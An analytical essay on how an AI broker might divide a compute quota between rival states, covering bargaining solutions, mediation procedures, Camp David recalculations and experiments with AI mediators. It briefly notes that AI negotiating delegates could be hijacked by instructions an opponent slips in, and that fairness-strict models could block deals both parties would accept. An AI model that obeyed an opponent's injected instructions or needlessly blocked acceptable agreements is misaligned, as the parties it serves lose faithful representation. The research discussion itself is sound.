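Favouring one state isn't always better. If each state has a 90% chance of being weak and effort is 11 times as burdensome for a weak state as for a strong one, an equal split yields a combined 0.9 and the best unequal split only 0.82. An unequal split also fails the label test if the broker always favours the same state. Choosing the favoured state by a public coin toss would fix that, although the loser would still have to explain its smaller share at home.

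### What AI could change

An AI broker could rely less on reports by making its own estimates. Suppose it correctly puts A's chance of winning at 0.7 and ignores any claim more than 0.05 away from that. The two states can then claim fallbacks of at most 0.65 and 0.25, which leaves a surplus of at least 0.1, so exaggeration can no longer make a deal look impossible. A state that exaggerates alone gains at most 0.025. But if the broker's estimate is off by more than 0.05, it would ignore a true report.

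Independent estimates also change what the states have a reason to fake. If the broker infers strength from satellite images and procurement records, a state can build decoys or publicise a misleading exercise. If the broker infers risk aversion from past behaviour, a state that wants more compute has a reason to act recklessly in a crisis. That could be worse than a false report, which doesn't endanger anyone by itself.

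A broker with its own information would also fall outside the model of Hörner and colleagues, whose mediator knows only what the states tell it. They cite research suggesting that some bias may help a mediator convey its own information credibly. For example, B might more readily believe a warning that A is strong if B thinks the broker favors B. This would complicate the case for a broker whose main selling point is neutrality.

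Confidential computation runs a program in a secure area of a chip, on data that the machine's owner can't read, and can give outsiders cryptographic evidence of which program is running. Both states could use it to check that the broker will keep their reports private, choose its proposals with the published probabilities and walk away when the programme requires it. But these checks may not make the states report honestly, since many participants in Casella and colleagues' experiment lied to a computer that followed a published programme.

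Secure hardware can keep a state's reports confidential, but it doesn't make them true. It could help a broker get evidence rather than claims, since a state might let a sealed program examine weapons tests or chip inventories that it would never show its rival. But the state would still choose which records to supply. A digital signature can show that a particular sensor produced a reading, but not that the sensor covered every data centre. Each state would also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, which might be based in the rival state.

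The proposals also reveal information that no hardware can protect, because the states have to see them. Under the mediator's programme above, a strong state that receives an offer of 0.7 learns that its rival has admitted to being weak, and it keeps that knowledge even if the agreement later breaks down.

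## Computing an outcome or running a fair procedure

The brokers described so far target an outcome: they choose a rule such as the Nash solution, work out which agreement it selects, and propose that agreement. A procedural broker runs a process whose rules treat both states alike, and accepts whatever agreement the states reach. In the running example, where A's utility is x and B's is √(1 − x), a broker targeting the Nash solution would propose 0.667 for A. A procedural broker would decide who speaks when and circulate drafts, but would not target any particular share for A.

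### What mediators mean by impartiality

Human mediators mostly describe their job in procedural terms. Under the International Mediation Institute's draft professional code (IMI, 2024), mediators must act without favouritism or bias, and the parties must make their own informed decisions without coercion. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes a similar common view that mediators should be neutral and shouldn't impose a solution.

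Guidance from the UN (2012) lists consent and impartiality among the fundamentals of mediation, and treats the parties' political will as the deciding factor. The UN's *Mediation process design* adds that parties who haven't consented are unlikely to negotiate in good faith. The eight fundamentals listed in UN News' *UN launches guidance to ensure effective conflict mediation* (2012) also include international law, so a UN mediator can object to the terms of an unlawful deal and remain impartial. Impartiality may also be hard to apply in practice. The UN's insistence on it surprised a specialist writing in Indisputably's *UN Guidance on Effective Mediation*, because impartiality looks very different in a ceasefire zone than in a boardroom.

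These norms govern how a mediator treats the parties, not how the parties divide the gains. A broker can compute the Nash solution and propose it without violating them, since either state can refuse. Concealing the formula would violate them, because the states could not then give informed consent.

### How a broker would compute an agreement

Mediator.ai is an online service that targets the Nash solution. Ian Clarke, the founder of the peer-to-peer network Freenet, launched it on 20 April 2026, according to EarlyTerms' *Mediator AI* (2026). Clarke, posting as sanity, wrote in *Show HN* that he had discovered Nash's solution after hiring a mediator for a prenuptial agreement, and wondered why nobody seemed to use it. He concluded that the obstacle was the utility function each party has to supply, which even experts struggle to write for a complicated deal.

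Mediator.ai begins by having a language model interview each party about its preferences. Such interviews can be accurate. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a dispute between roommates by talking to either an AI system or a professional mediator. The AI inferred their preferences with 36% less error. But it also affirmed what students said almost twice as often, and the students who talked to it then rated the issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a human rated them as less important. The sample is small, but a broker that readily affirms what each state says might harden the positions it is trying to measure. A revised prompt reduced the affirmation to about the human level.

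Preferences also change during a dispute. Hale and Gratch asked participants in a simulated quarrel over an online purchase to state their preferences by dividing 100 points among the issues, and to state them again afterwards. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.58, so a broker would have to decide which answers to use.

The broker then turns the answers into utilities. Clarke found that language models are poor at estimating utilities directly but good at predicting which of two drafts a party would prefer. Comparisons give only a ranking, which isn't enough for Nash's rule, so the broker needs a further assumption. A standard one, also used for chess ratings, is that the difference in utility between two drafts equals ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the model picks the better draft.

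Suppose the model prefers half the quota to nothing for B in 96% of its answers, and the whole to half in 74%. Half is then worth 75% as much to B as the whole. If a more consistent model gives 99% and 90%, half is worth 68%. With a utility curve of the form (1 − x)^a, A's Nash share is 0.71 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. Both models rank B's outcomes in the same order, but their difference in consistency changes A's share by 0.07. The percentages also don't measure which gambles B would accept, which is what Nash's utilities represent.

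Mediator.ai then uses a genetic algorithm to search for an agreement, repeatedly altering and combining drafts and keeping those that score best. Someone has to choose the first drafts and the permitted alterations, and this choice can steer the result in the ways described in the section on options.

The broker also needs a disagreement point, which is what each state gets if talks fail. One reader of sanity's post objected that the service seemed to have no notion of power, and another replied that Nash's theory already accounts for it. Power enters the theory through these fallbacks, but only if the broker estimates them correctly and decides that power should count.

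With these inputs, finding the Nash solution is ordinary optimisation. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, instead trained a model to produce it directly. Like many image generators, theirs is a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step, in this case into a pair of utilities. In the final steps, they push the pair towards a larger product of gains and away from utilities below either party's fallback. The table shows the product of gains as a percentage of the largest possible.

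| Data | Model that imitates the recorded outcomes | Diffusion without the push | Diffusion with the push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic problems | 40.1% | 24.3% | 99.5% |
| People dividing camping supplies | 0.03% | 5.6% | 54.2% |
| Negotiations over books, hats and balls | 61.8% | 67.5% | 88.7% |

A score of 54% could mean that each party got about 74% of what it would have gained under the Nash solution. The imitating model did badly on the camping data, although every deal it proposed was acceptable to both parties. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because people often settle for deals that leave gains unclaimed. A broker trained mainly on past treaties might well have the same fault.

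The results support an interstate broker less strongly than they might appear to. The researchers picked the settings that scored best on the test data, so the scores probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. The method requires the fallbacks and priorities as inputs. It also assumes that the efficient pairs of utilities form a quarter-circle of radius 1. In the linear quota problem they form a straight line, so the model could assign each state 0.71 of a quota that totals 1. The model produces utilities rather than terms, so someone still has to find an agreement that delivers them.

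Finally, the broker has to explain its proposal. It could correctly tell B that another 0.01 of the quota would raise B's utility by 1.5% and lower A's by the same percentage, but B can't check this without examining the utility curves. B would learn more from a list of the inputs that shows how much changing each one would change the proposal.

### Taking turns to make offers

A procedural broker could have the states take turns making proposals. State A proposes a division, state B accepts or refuses, and after a refusal B makes the next proposal. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed this game in 1982, assuming that both players lose by delay.

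Suppose both utilities are linear and each refusal multiplies the value of any later agreement by 0.9. Let s be the share a state keeps when it is its turn to propose. If B refuses A's offer, B will get s in the next round, which is worth 0.9s to it now. A therefore offers B 0.9s and keeps the rest, so s = 1 − 0.9s, which gives s ≈ 0.526. This is the only equilibrium in which neither state relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out, and the states agree immediately. The table gives A's share for different losses from delay.

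| Value left after each refusal | Linear utilities, A first | Linear utilities, B first | Risk-averse B, A first | Risk-averse B, B first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.857 | 0.429 |
| 90% | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.701 | 0.631 |
| 99% | 0.503 | 0.497 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| Nash solution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

As Kıbrıs recounts, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in 1986 that the result approaches the Nash solution as the states become more patient. Shortening the delay between offers has the same effect. Moving from the offer A would make to the one B would make multiplies A's utility by 0.9 and divides B's by 0.9, so both offers have the same product of utilities. The Nash solution, which maximizes that product, lies between the two offers, and both move toward it as the delay shortens.

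A broker that referees rapid offers between equally patient states steers them towards the Nash solution, even if it was not designed to. The disagreement point in this procedure is what each state gets during a deadlock. By the outside-option principle, what a state could get by walking out only sets a minimum on what it gets from a deal.

### Games that lead to a formula

The Nash program is economists' effort to connect bargaining formulas with the equilibria of explicit games. Nash gave the first example in 1953, a game in which both parties simultaneously state the utility they demand. They get what they demand if the demands are compatible, and otherwise they probably get only their fallbacks. As the probability that incompatible demands leave them with only their fallbacks approaches one, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution.

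Other games yield other solutions. An auction that Hervé Moulin designed in 1984, for example, yields the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In outline, each state bids a number between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder proposes an agreement. If the other state rejects it, a lottery gives that state either its best possible outcome, with a probability equal to the winning bid, or no deal. If A wins the running example with a bid of 0.5, it must offer B a utility of 0.5 and keeps 0.75 of the quota. B would have done better to bid slightly more, give A about half the quota and keep a utility of about 0.71. Bidding stops at 0.618, where each state gets the same utility whether it wins or loses.

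In 1986, Eric van Damme studied a game in which each party names a bargaining rule instead of a share. If the two rules conflict, the game removes every outcome that would give a party more than its own rule would give it, applies both rules to what remains, and repeats. Suppose A names the Nash rule, which gives it 0.667 of the quota, and B names Kalai–Smorodinsky, which gives A 0.618. The cuts never remove the Nash outcome, so by contraction independence the Nash rule still selects it. But the share that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A rises with each cut, to 0.644, then 0.656, then 0.661, approaching 0.667. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name the Nash rule.

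The game settles conflicts by removing options, which favours the Nash solution because that rule ignores such removals. A different way of settling conflicts could favour another rule, so the result doesn't show that states would choose the Nash solution themselves.

A designer can also choose a bargaining rule first and then design a procedure that implements it. Kıbrıs cites a class of games by Eiichi Miyagawa that can implement a wide range of bargaining rules. Someone who wanted a particular rule could therefore present it to the states as a neutral procedure, so the states should ask what outcome a procedure leads to before they agree to it.

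### Dividing packages and assigning points

Under divide and choose, one state splits everything into two packages and the other picks one. For a single quota with linear utilities, this produces equal shares. With several issues, the result depends on what the divider knows.

In the earlier example, A values all the compute at 70 points and all the inspection posts at 30, while B's values are the reverse. If A divides and knows B's values, it can put all the compute and just under 29% of the posts in one package. B takes the remaining posts, which are worth slightly more than 50 points to it, and A gets almost 79. If A doesn't know B's values, it can protect itself by making two packages worth 50 points each to A, such as 71% of the compute in one and everything else in the other. B then takes the second package and gets about 79, leaving A with 50. Neither division produces the trade worth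 70 to each.

Adjusted Winner, a method by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor, does reach that trade if both states are honest. As NYU's *Adjusted Winner* explains, each side secretly spreads 100 points over the issues, and each issue goes to the side that put more points on it. The side with the higher total then hands issues, or parts of them, to the other side until the totals are equal. It starts with the issue where the ratio of its own points to the other side's is smallest.

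FIU's *MGF 1107/ Classroom examples/ Chapter 13* lists the following points, which Brams and Taylor invented to represent Israel and Egypt at Camp David in 1978.

| Issue | Israel | Egypt | First goes to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sinai | 35 | 55 | Egypt |
| Diplomatic recognition of Israel | 10 | 5 | Israel |
| West Bank and Gaza | 20 | 10 | Israel |
| Linking the accords to Palestinian autonomy | 10 | 5 | Israel |
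| Recognition of Palestinian rights | 5 | 20 | Egypt |
| Jerusalem | 20 | 5 | Israel |

Israel starts with 60 points and Egypt with 75. The ratio of Egypt's points to Israel's is 55/35 for Sinai and 20/5 for Palestinian rights, so the adjustment begins with Sinai, which has the lower ratio. If Israel gets a fraction p of Sinai, the totals are equal when 60 + 35p = 75 − 55p, which makes p one-sixth and gives each side 65.8 points. Brams and Togman list three properties of such a settlement in *Camp David*: each side gets at least 50 of its own points and so doesn't envy the other, both get the same number, and no other settlement is better for both.

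Adjusted Winner is described as a procedure, but it produces the outcome that a bargaining rule would choose. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) prove in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* that it always maximises the smaller of the two parties' point totals. This outcome is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when each party's fallback is to get nothing and its best outcome is to get everything.

That fallback doesn't fit the example well. Israel already held Sinai, and diplomatic recognition was the only issue on which it needed an agreement to get what it wanted. If the points are taken literally, the status quo was worth 90 to Israel, so it should have rejected a settlement worth 65.8. The points leave out the value of peace, which would have to be large to justify the deal. A broker using this method for a compute quota would need to check separately that each state preferred the result to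 no deal.

The guarantees also depend on both states reporting their points honestly. In the compute example, suppose A knows B's values and claims to value compute at 31 and the posts at 69. A still wins the compute but now seems far behind, so B must hand over 28% of the posts. A gets 78.4 points by its true values, and B gets 50.4. If B also misreports its values in this way, each state wins the issue it cares less about and gets 30 points.

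NYU considers manipulation unlikely in practice because one side would need precise knowledge that the other lacked, but intelligence agencies exist partly to acquire such knowledge. NYU also points out that an honest party always gets at least half its points, which is a valuable guarantee. Aziz and colleagues find that, with a suitable way of breaking ties, strategic play has equilibria that are efficient and preserve at least three-quarters of the total that honest play would produce.

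Much of the negotiation happens before the method begins. According to NYU, the parties must first agree on what the issues are and what winning each would mean, and should expect hard bargaining over both. The issues must also be separable. If inspection posts matter more to a state that has less compute, its points for the two issues can't simply be added.

### Revising a single text

With a single negotiating text, the mediator writes a draft and asks each side to criticise it, but not to accept it or write a rival draft. The mediator revises the text until it can find no further improvement, then asks both sides to accept or reject it. The American team used this method at Camp David. The method lets leaders delay any visible concession until the whole deal is ready.

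Aalto University's *Mediation Process Tasks in Preference Identification* describes a more formal version called Joint Gains. The mediator starts from a current alternative and uses pairwise comparisons to find which direction each participant wants to move. The mediator then calculates a direction that benefits everyone, asks how far along it each participant wants to go, and repeats the process. Gupta and colleagues propose a mediator that works in a similar way.

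If every revision must benefit both states, the first draft limits the outcomes they can reach. Suppose it gives A 70% of both the compute and the posts, which is worth 70 points to A and 30 to B. Trades can then take A as high as 87, but B can never get more than 70. If the draft had favoured B instead, the limits would be reversed. The ordinary single text is less restrictive because nobody has accepted the first draft, though it may still anchor the discussion.

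An AI broker could write such drafts quickly. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, developed a mediator that represents each document as a point in space, looks for a compromise between two groups' documents, and asks members to vote on it. In their basic model, people approve a text if it is closer to their ideal than a fixed status quo is. The procedure therefore depends on a baseline and a measure of distance. The distance measure is risky for treaties because it could place "inspectors may enter" and "inspectors may not enter" close together, although they have opposite meanings.

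### Equal rules and unequal states

A broker can bias a result without choosing it, although supporters of procedural brokers claim otherwise. In the alternating-offers table, for example, the state that proposes first gets more. A broker can largely fix that by tossing a coin for the first turn or keeping delays short.

Unequal patience is harder to correct. If offers follow each other quickly, the result approaches a weighted Nash solution in which each state's weight is proportional to the other's discount rate. Suppose A discounts the future at 5% a year and B at 10%, perhaps because B's government faces an election. A then gets two-thirds of the quota when utilities are linear and 0.8 of it in the running example, even though the broker has treated both states identically and its procedure passes the label test. A broker that targets an outcome could ignore impatience by giving the states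 equal weights, although an impatient state might still accept less in direct talks.

Unequal skill has a similar effect. *PieArena* (2026) ranks language models by having them negotiate against each other, and draws on more than 25,000 transcripts. If two states send AI delegates of different quality, equal speaking time won't make up for the difference. The negotiation researcher Jared Curhan told MIT Sloan that AI delegates also "can be exploited in ways humans cannot be exploited". Because they are designed to follow instructions, an opponent may be able to slip them instructions of its own.

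The broker could offer both states the same delegate, but a state that already has a better delegate would have no reason to accept. Computing the outcome reduces what a state can gain by haggling, although a skilled state could still benefit from choosing carefully what it reports to the broker.

### Consent and the ability to object

The main advantage of a fair procedure is that the states make the decisions themselves. Both designs let a state refuse the final agreement, but a computed proposal can make it harder to refuse. If the broker has announced that 0.667 is the even-handed share, a government that rejects it looks unreasonable, even if the broker used the wrong utility curve. A government that helped write the terms can also defend them at home as its own, which probably makes it more likely to abide by them.

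Objecting is also easier under a procedure, at least for a state with few technical experts. Its diplomats can dispute a clause in a draft without knowing bargaining theory, but they would need specialists to dispute a fitted utility function. On the other hand, inspectors can rerun a published computation with different inputs to find out what caused a result. They can't test in this way whether a delegation's fatigue changed the outcome of a summit.

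Another difficulty, raised in the discussion under sanity's post, is why the stronger party would voluntarily use a mediator that reduces its power. A strong state has less reason to fear a procedure, because its patience and skill will still affect the outcome. This makes it easier to get both states to accept a procedural broker, but it also gives the weaker state a reason for caution.

### Combining the two designs

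A broker could compute several proposals and let the states choose. In the running example, it might offer A 0.618 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, 0.667 under Nash and 0.75 under the relative utilitarian solution. If each state may strike out one proposal, A removes the lowest share and B the highest, which leaves 0.667. But if the broker had listed an equal split instead of the relative utilitarian share, the same process would have left 0.618. The states should therefore agree on the list of rules before they see the resulting shares.

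*Bargaining Over Bias* proposes a different combination for groups that must set fairness standards for an AI system. Its method takes the median of their positions and then applies Nash bargaining. The method is less useful between two states, where the median is the midpoint between their positions and either state could move it by taking a more extreme position.

The decision analyst Howard Raiffa suggested in 1985 that a third party try to improve a deal after the parties have struck it. The states first negotiate however they like and sign an agreement. They then tell the broker their preferences in confidence, and it looks for an agreement both would prefer. Either state can reject the improvement and keep the original deal, which now serves as the disagreement point.

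Suppose the states in the compute example have agreed to give A 60% of both issues, a split worth 60 points to A and 40 to B. All the rules in the table improve on this for both states, but by different amounts.

| Rule for dividing the improvement | A's points | B's points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 73.9 | 60.9 |
| Egalitarian | 76 | 56 |

The method needs at least two issues, or some other source of unexploited gain. If the states are dividing only compute and each wants as much as possible, any deal that uses the whole quota is already efficient, so the broker cannot improve it for both states.

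The states' consent to the first deal gives the broker a baseline that neither can easily dispute, and a failed second round can't start a war. But if the states expect a second round, they will bargain over the first deal with the second in mind. How much a state gains from a better first deal depends on the rule. Moving the first deal from an equal split to 60–40 raises A's final total from 70 to 76 under the egalitarian solution, but only to 71.4 under the Nash solution.

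## Evidence from experiments and past disputes

A broker has little use for a formula whose proposals the parties would reject. Most of the evidence on what people accept comes from laboratory experiments in which pairs divide small sums of real money, usually knowing how much each deal would pay each of them.

### Equal gains or equal sacrifices

In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) had pairs bargain face to face over chips that could be worth more to one player than to the other. Suppose there are 60 chips, each worth 2 cents to the first player and 1 cent to the second. The Nash solution gives each player 30 chips. Equal gains would give the first player 20 chips and the second 40, so that both earn 40 cents. Equal sacrifices would give the first player 40 and the second 20, so that both end up 40 cents short of their best outcome.

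According to Nalebuff, the participants came closer to equal sacrifices than to equal gains. But Navarro and Veszteg cite the same experiment as evidence that people tend towards equal earnings, which in a game like this one means equal gains. The two readings are hard to reconcile, so the experiment only weakly supports either principle.

A game from a 1979 experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf provides clearer evidence, though they reported only nine agreements. Nalebuff counts three exactly at equal gains and five close to it. In the ninth, the players went past equal sacrifices and nearly reached the relative utilitarian solution.

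Navarro and Veszteg add that the tendency towards equal earnings in these early experiments seems to depend on what the players know about each other's payoffs. A broker that keeps each state's valuations secret may therefore weaken that tendency.

### Which axioms people follow

Navarro and Veszteg's own experiment is a much larger test. The participants were 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students. In each round, pairs divided 150 virtual hens, and each person played up to 12 rounds with a new anonymous partner each time. The researchers varied how many eggs each player's hens laid, what each player would get without a deal, and whether a heavy tax applied to earnings above some limit. Each player could see the other's figures.

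The experiment contradicted scale invariance, the property of the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions that doubling the value of one player's hens shouldn't change the split. When every hen laid one egg, nearly everyone split the hens 75–75. When one player's hens laid two eggs each, the most common agreement gave that player 50 hens and the other 100, so both earned the same.

The results were fairly consistent with both contraction independence and individual monotonicity. A tax that applied only to earnings players would not have agreed to anyway made no significant difference. When the tax ruled out the usual equal-earnings deal, the taxed player earned less. The egalitarian solution satisfies both properties.

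The next table compares the agreements with several rules, including deal-me-out, which uses each side's fallback only as the minimum that side must receive. Some agreements count toward more than one percentage because different rules sometimes recommend the same deal.

| Rule | Average distance from the agreements | Agreements that matched exactly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43% |
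| Egalitarian | 15.2 | 24% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 28% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 13% |
| Equal earnings, ignoring fallbacks | 20.6 | 46% |

Fallbacks mattered less in the experiment than the formulas predict. With linear utilities, a party should gain 0.5 for each unit added to its fallback, but the actual gain was typically about 0.1, and about 0.3 in the most unequal rounds.

Players' willingness to accept less than their fallback for the sake of equality fell as the loss grew. When an equal agreement left the better-placed player 17% below the fallback, 32% of agreements were equal. At 44% below, about 19% were equal, and at 62% below, none were.

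About 14% of pairs reached no agreement, although both players could have gained from a deal in every round. In 64% of these failures, the player with the worse fallback refused to earn less than the other, even when the first offer would have left that player better off than no deal. A broker that designs its proposals only to keep the stronger state from walking out could therefore lose the weaker one.

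Participants earned about €11 in Paris or ¥1,100 in Tokyo, plus a fee for turning up. The results were similar in both cities, and also when the researchers used tokens instead of hens with another 84 volunteers.

### A direct test of Nash against the egalitarian rule

Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello, in *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, tested the Nash solution against Kalai's proportional solutions. A buyer with a stock of tokens and a seller who could produce a good bargained over quantity and price. When the buyer had enough tokens to pay for the most efficient quantity, the two theories predicted the same deal, and the results implied that buyers and sellers had equal bargaining power, in which case Kalai's rule is the egalitarian solution.

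The researchers then gave buyers too few tokens. The theories' predictions differ in this case, because under the Nash solution a buyer who receives more tokens can end up with a smaller gain, while under the egalitarian solution both players' gains rise together. The agreements strongly supported the egalitarian solution. But both players got nothing without a deal, so the experiment couldn't distinguish that solution from deal-me-out. Its results are therefore consistent with Navarro and Veszteg's but don't show how much weight fallbacks should get.

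People sometimes accept inequality for a larger total. Duffy and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs chatted online about which of two or three fixed allocations to accept. When the equal allocation was efficient but had a smaller total, a substantial share of participants chose the unequal one with the largest total. This gives the utilitarian solution some support, at least where the options force a choice between equality and the largest total.

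A defender of the Nash solution could reply that these experiments measure money, whereas the solution applies to utility. If a player dislikes earning more than a partner, money doesn't measure that player's utility, and the researchers have drawn the wrong feasible set. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a broker much, because a broker would also have to start from something measurable, such as money or compute.

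### Camp David with different numbers

Scholars have also applied fair-division methods to disputes between states. In the best-known case, Brams and Togman used the 1978 agreement between Israel and Egypt to illustrate Adjusted Winner, the method in which each side spreads 100 points over the issues. In the version described earlier, each side gets 65.8 points and Israel keeps one-sixth of Sinai. In reality, Egypt recovered all of Sinai but accepted limits on its forces there.

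This could count as a near match, especially if the limits on Egypt's forces are treated as a substitute for Israel's sixth. But Brams and Taylor invented the points, and small changes to Israel's points change the result greatly.

| Assumption | Israel's share of Sinai |
| --- | --- |
| Brams and Taylor's points | one-sixth |
| Israel puts 10 more points on Sinai and 10 fewer on Jerusalem | one-quarter |
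| Israel puts 10 fewer on Sinai and 10 more on Jerusalem | one-sixteenth |
| Israel puts 15 fewer on Sinai and 15 more on Jerusalem | none |
| Brams and Taylor's points, with gains counted from the situation before the talks | all |

An analyst who knows how the talks ended can therefore reproduce the result by moving 15 of Israel's points. This would not be dishonest, since nobody knows Israel's true points to within 15, but it makes a match between the method's result and the actual agreement weak evidence for the method.

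The last row changes the baseline rather than the points. On the invented points, the situation before the talks was worth 90 to Israel and 5 to Egypt. If the broker measures gains from that baseline, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all leave Israel with all of Sinai. Israel also gets recognition, and in return Egypt gets all or part of what it wants on Palestinian rights.

This is plainly not what happened, probably because Israel feared another war with Egypt and wanted peace enough to make concessions for it. The harm of continued hostility may have mattered more to the outcome than anything the points include.

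Pacific Standard magazine reports Brams's view that Adjusted Winner could have overcome many of the difficulties at Camp David. He may be right, but a recalculation can't test this, because the two leaders might never have agreed on the list of issues or revealed their priorities.

In 1996 Brams also proposed fair division for the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, which China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei claim in whole or in part. Adjusted Winner works for two parties, so using it there means first combining the claimants into two sides. Vietnam and the Philippines have conflicting claims, so if they were on the same side, they would still have to negotiate a division between themselves. The claimants would also have to value areas whose oil and gas reserves are uncertain.

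### AI mediators in small disputes

The experiments with AI mediators instead measure whether a mediator helps people reach a deal or improve one. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer over a basketball jersey, a refund and two hostile reviews. Some had an AI mediator built on GPT-5, some had a human one, and the rest had none. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue.

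| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human mediator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| Ended without agreement | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Openings the mediator used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | – | 7% |

The AI suggested trade-offs more than five times as often as the people did. Another language model also rated sellers as expressing less anger, fear and sadness after the AI's messages. But the differences in the share of disputes that ended without agreement could easily be due to chance.

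The effect on the two sides' combined points is uncertain too. The AI's advantage over human mediators seemed to grow when the sides' priorities differed more and there was more to gain from trading, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The same pattern was significant for the seller's points but not for the buyer's.

The comparison favors the AI somewhat, because the human mediators were untrained online workers. An AI system, GPT-4o, played the buyer in every dispute. The experiment therefore doesn't show how an AI mediator would compare with a professional or affect two angry people.

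Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested Raiffa's idea of improving a deal after the parties have struck it in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. They recruited 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web domain. In half the conditions, a language model then interviewed the buyer and seller separately, promised confidentiality, and proposed a replacement deal that took effect only if both accepted.

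Both sides accepted the new terms written by the language model in 65 of 75 pairs. Earlier software did less well. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, the system made the parties renegotiate with each other. Of the 163 pairs that had reached inefficient deals, only 52 entered this second stage and 21 improved on their deal. People who went through the language model procedure rated their final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for people who kept their original deal.

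But the model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. It added terms that most pairs hadn't discussed, such as payment dates, the transfer of the domain and written guarantees. These may well have been useful, but they hardly addressed the conflict between buyer and seller. The high acceptance rate is encouraging for a broker that looks for overlooked gains, but it is almost no evidence about one that tells two states how to split a quota.

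People in the comparison group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction in the ratings may have come from the attention or from hearing the offer described as good for both sides. Yang and Nyarko also measured what people said about their deals, not what the deals were worth to them.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, has built a simulator of a Russian–Ukrainian peace agreement. The simulator evaluates possible terms on territory, security, justice and economics. It draws on 374 past peace agreements, experts' judgments about trade-offs and data from games that experts played, according to IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025), which summarises an article in The Economist. A collection of signed agreements is a better guide to what treaties contain than to what governments will accept, because it leaves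 out the talks that failed.

### How language models divide things

A developer may not need a formula if a capable language model already has a sensible idea of fairness. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models to arbitrate ten division problems that other researchers had given to people. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

In one of their illustrations, one person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving the third item to the first person and the first item to the second is worth 35 to each, but it wastes the remaining item. The allocation that is best for the worse-off person gives the first person 45 and the second 65. The allocation with the largest total gives them 80 and 40 respectively. It also has the largest product, so it is the Nash choice if lotteries and transfers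 are unavailable.

People often preferred to make outcomes as equal as possible, but the models rarely did unless the equal outcome was also envy-free, meaning neither person preferred the other's share. Yet when the researchers listed the possible allocations and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the equal one. All four models also changed their answers when the researchers made the model one of the recipients, while people's answers did not change significantly when they were recipients.

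These models are old, but newer ones are also sensitive to how the task is set up. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave several models the same questions that 150 people had answered. Each participant played one of four pirates dividing ten items, and judged whether a given share was acceptable or whether to swap it for another pirate's. The models matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time, and the more advanced models did no better than smaller ones.

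The models were generally stricter than people, who accepted about half the time when a share met only a relaxed standard of fairness. The most advanced models almost never accepted such shares. Han and colleagues point out that strictness isn't the same as caution, since a model that holds out for perfect fairness could block a deal that both sides would have accepted.

They also examined the written reasoning of three models. When the question was whether a share was acceptable, the reasoning tended to test whether it was a quarter of the total or whether the model would prefer anyone else's share. It mostly covered only the model's own payoff when the question was whether to swap. If a developer doesn't choose a fairness rule for a broker, the broker will therefore apply one anyway, and which one may depend on how the prompt is worded.

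The study is limited as evidence about brokers. Most of the human answers came from the United States and Canada, and the pirates had no fallbacks, special needs or prior claims. The models also judged their own shares instead of proposing a division between two other parties.

Language models behave differently again when they bargain. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and agents programmed to maximise their gains in the same trading game. The programmed agents often rejected offers, and people made concessions out of a sense of fairness. The language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), two open-weight models from OpenAI claimed items on a shared table without communicating and behaved most like agents designed to cooperate. The larger model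 earned more for both players, but extra reasoning didn't help.

Being ready to agree doesn't guarantee a good agreement. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks, such as renting a flat, where both sides could gain by trading price against other terms. The models usually reached a deal but missed many of these trades. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards large joint gains. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

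It would be easy to test a broker by trying out thousands of proposals on AI delegates, but if the delegates accept most offers, their consent is weak evidence that a proposal is fair or that a government would sign it.

### Would rival states accept a computed deal?

None of these studies put a computed division in front of two hostile governments, and it is hard to guess even which way higher stakes would change the results. In one experiment that Duffy and colleagues cite, negotiations failed less often when there was more money to divide. But the students in Paris and Tokyo became less willing to accept equality as they had to give up more for it. If a race would be worth 0.75 of the quota to A, an equal split would give A a third less than its fallback. Some students accepted sacrifices of that size, but a government that believed its security depended on the difference almost certainly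 would not.

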